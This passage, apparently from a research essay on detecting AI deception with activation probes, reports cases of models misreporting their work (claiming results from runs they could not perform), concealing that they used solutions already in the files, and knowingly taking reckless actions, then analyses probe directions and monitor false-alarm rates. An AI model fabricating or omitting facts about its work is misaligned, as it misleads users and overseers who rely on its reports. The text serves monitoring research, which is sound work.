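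Later cards report similar patterns. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 appeared aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive while it carried them out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a coding session in which the model claimed that one strategy had won "in my runs", although it had no means of running anything. A network that translates activations into text, applied at those words, described the passage as fabricated.

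This is close to the comparison a lie detector needs, because the model apparently represented that its own claim had no basis. But the translating network is not a linear probe, so the finding doesn't show that a single direction holds this information. Such tools can also invent details, as Anthropic acknowledged about the earlier version it used for Mythos Preview. The transcripts came mostly from an early version of the model, and monitoring had already flagged them, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

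The September card also reports a measure of omission. In 70% of cases where a coding task's solution was already in the files, the model found and used it without telling the user. Those answers need not contain any false statements, so a probe for false statements could miss them all.

### What to expect from each part

The chances of finding a single direction differ from part to part:

| Part | One direction? | Reason |
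|---|---|---|
| Whether the model represents a claim as true | Likely | One probe covers many subjects, given varied training data |
| Whether an answer contradicts that belief | Likely, once the model has compared the two | Probes on answers detect both instructed and spontaneous fabrication |
| Whether the model is leaving out something important | Possible, but harder | The answer may be entirely true, and the model must represent the missing fact as relevant |
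| What the other person knows | Plausible | It changes concealment, and single neurons in people track others' beliefs, but these studies did not look for its direction in a model |
| Concealment as a subject or activity | Yes | Several models have latents for it, which are also active on fiction |
| The aim to mislead | Possible for an explicit plan | A model that deceives through many small habits may have no such plan to read |
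| Whose aim it is | Probably a nonlinear combination | The model has to bind the aim to the user, a character or itself |

The last row is only a prediction. A model could compute whether it is trying to mislead the user and store the result along one direction. But researchers have no reliable examples of a model's own deceptive aims to train or test a probe on, so they could not yet recognise such a direction if they found it.

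Some monitors don't need the last row. A false report about test results harms the user whether it comes from an intent to deceive or from the model playing a careless engineer. To detect such reports, it is probably best to probe the answer itself, training on spontaneous deception and several types of omission, with fiction and honest answers under pressure as counterexamples.

Adding probes increases false alarms. If each of 16 probes raised a false alarm on 1% of honest conversations, and their errors were independent, about 15% of honest conversations would set off at least one. The highly correlated probes would add fewer false alarms but catch fewer new cases.

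Long tasks make this worse. *AgentDecept* (2026) trains separate probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation in AI agents, and scores a whole task by its most suspicious token. This can catch a brief lie in a long record. But if one honest token in 10,000 crossed the alarm threshold, and tokens were independent, an honest task of 5,000 tokens would have a 39% chance of raising an alarm. The threshold would have to be much stricter than for a single answer, or each alarm would need a closer check before anyone acted on it.
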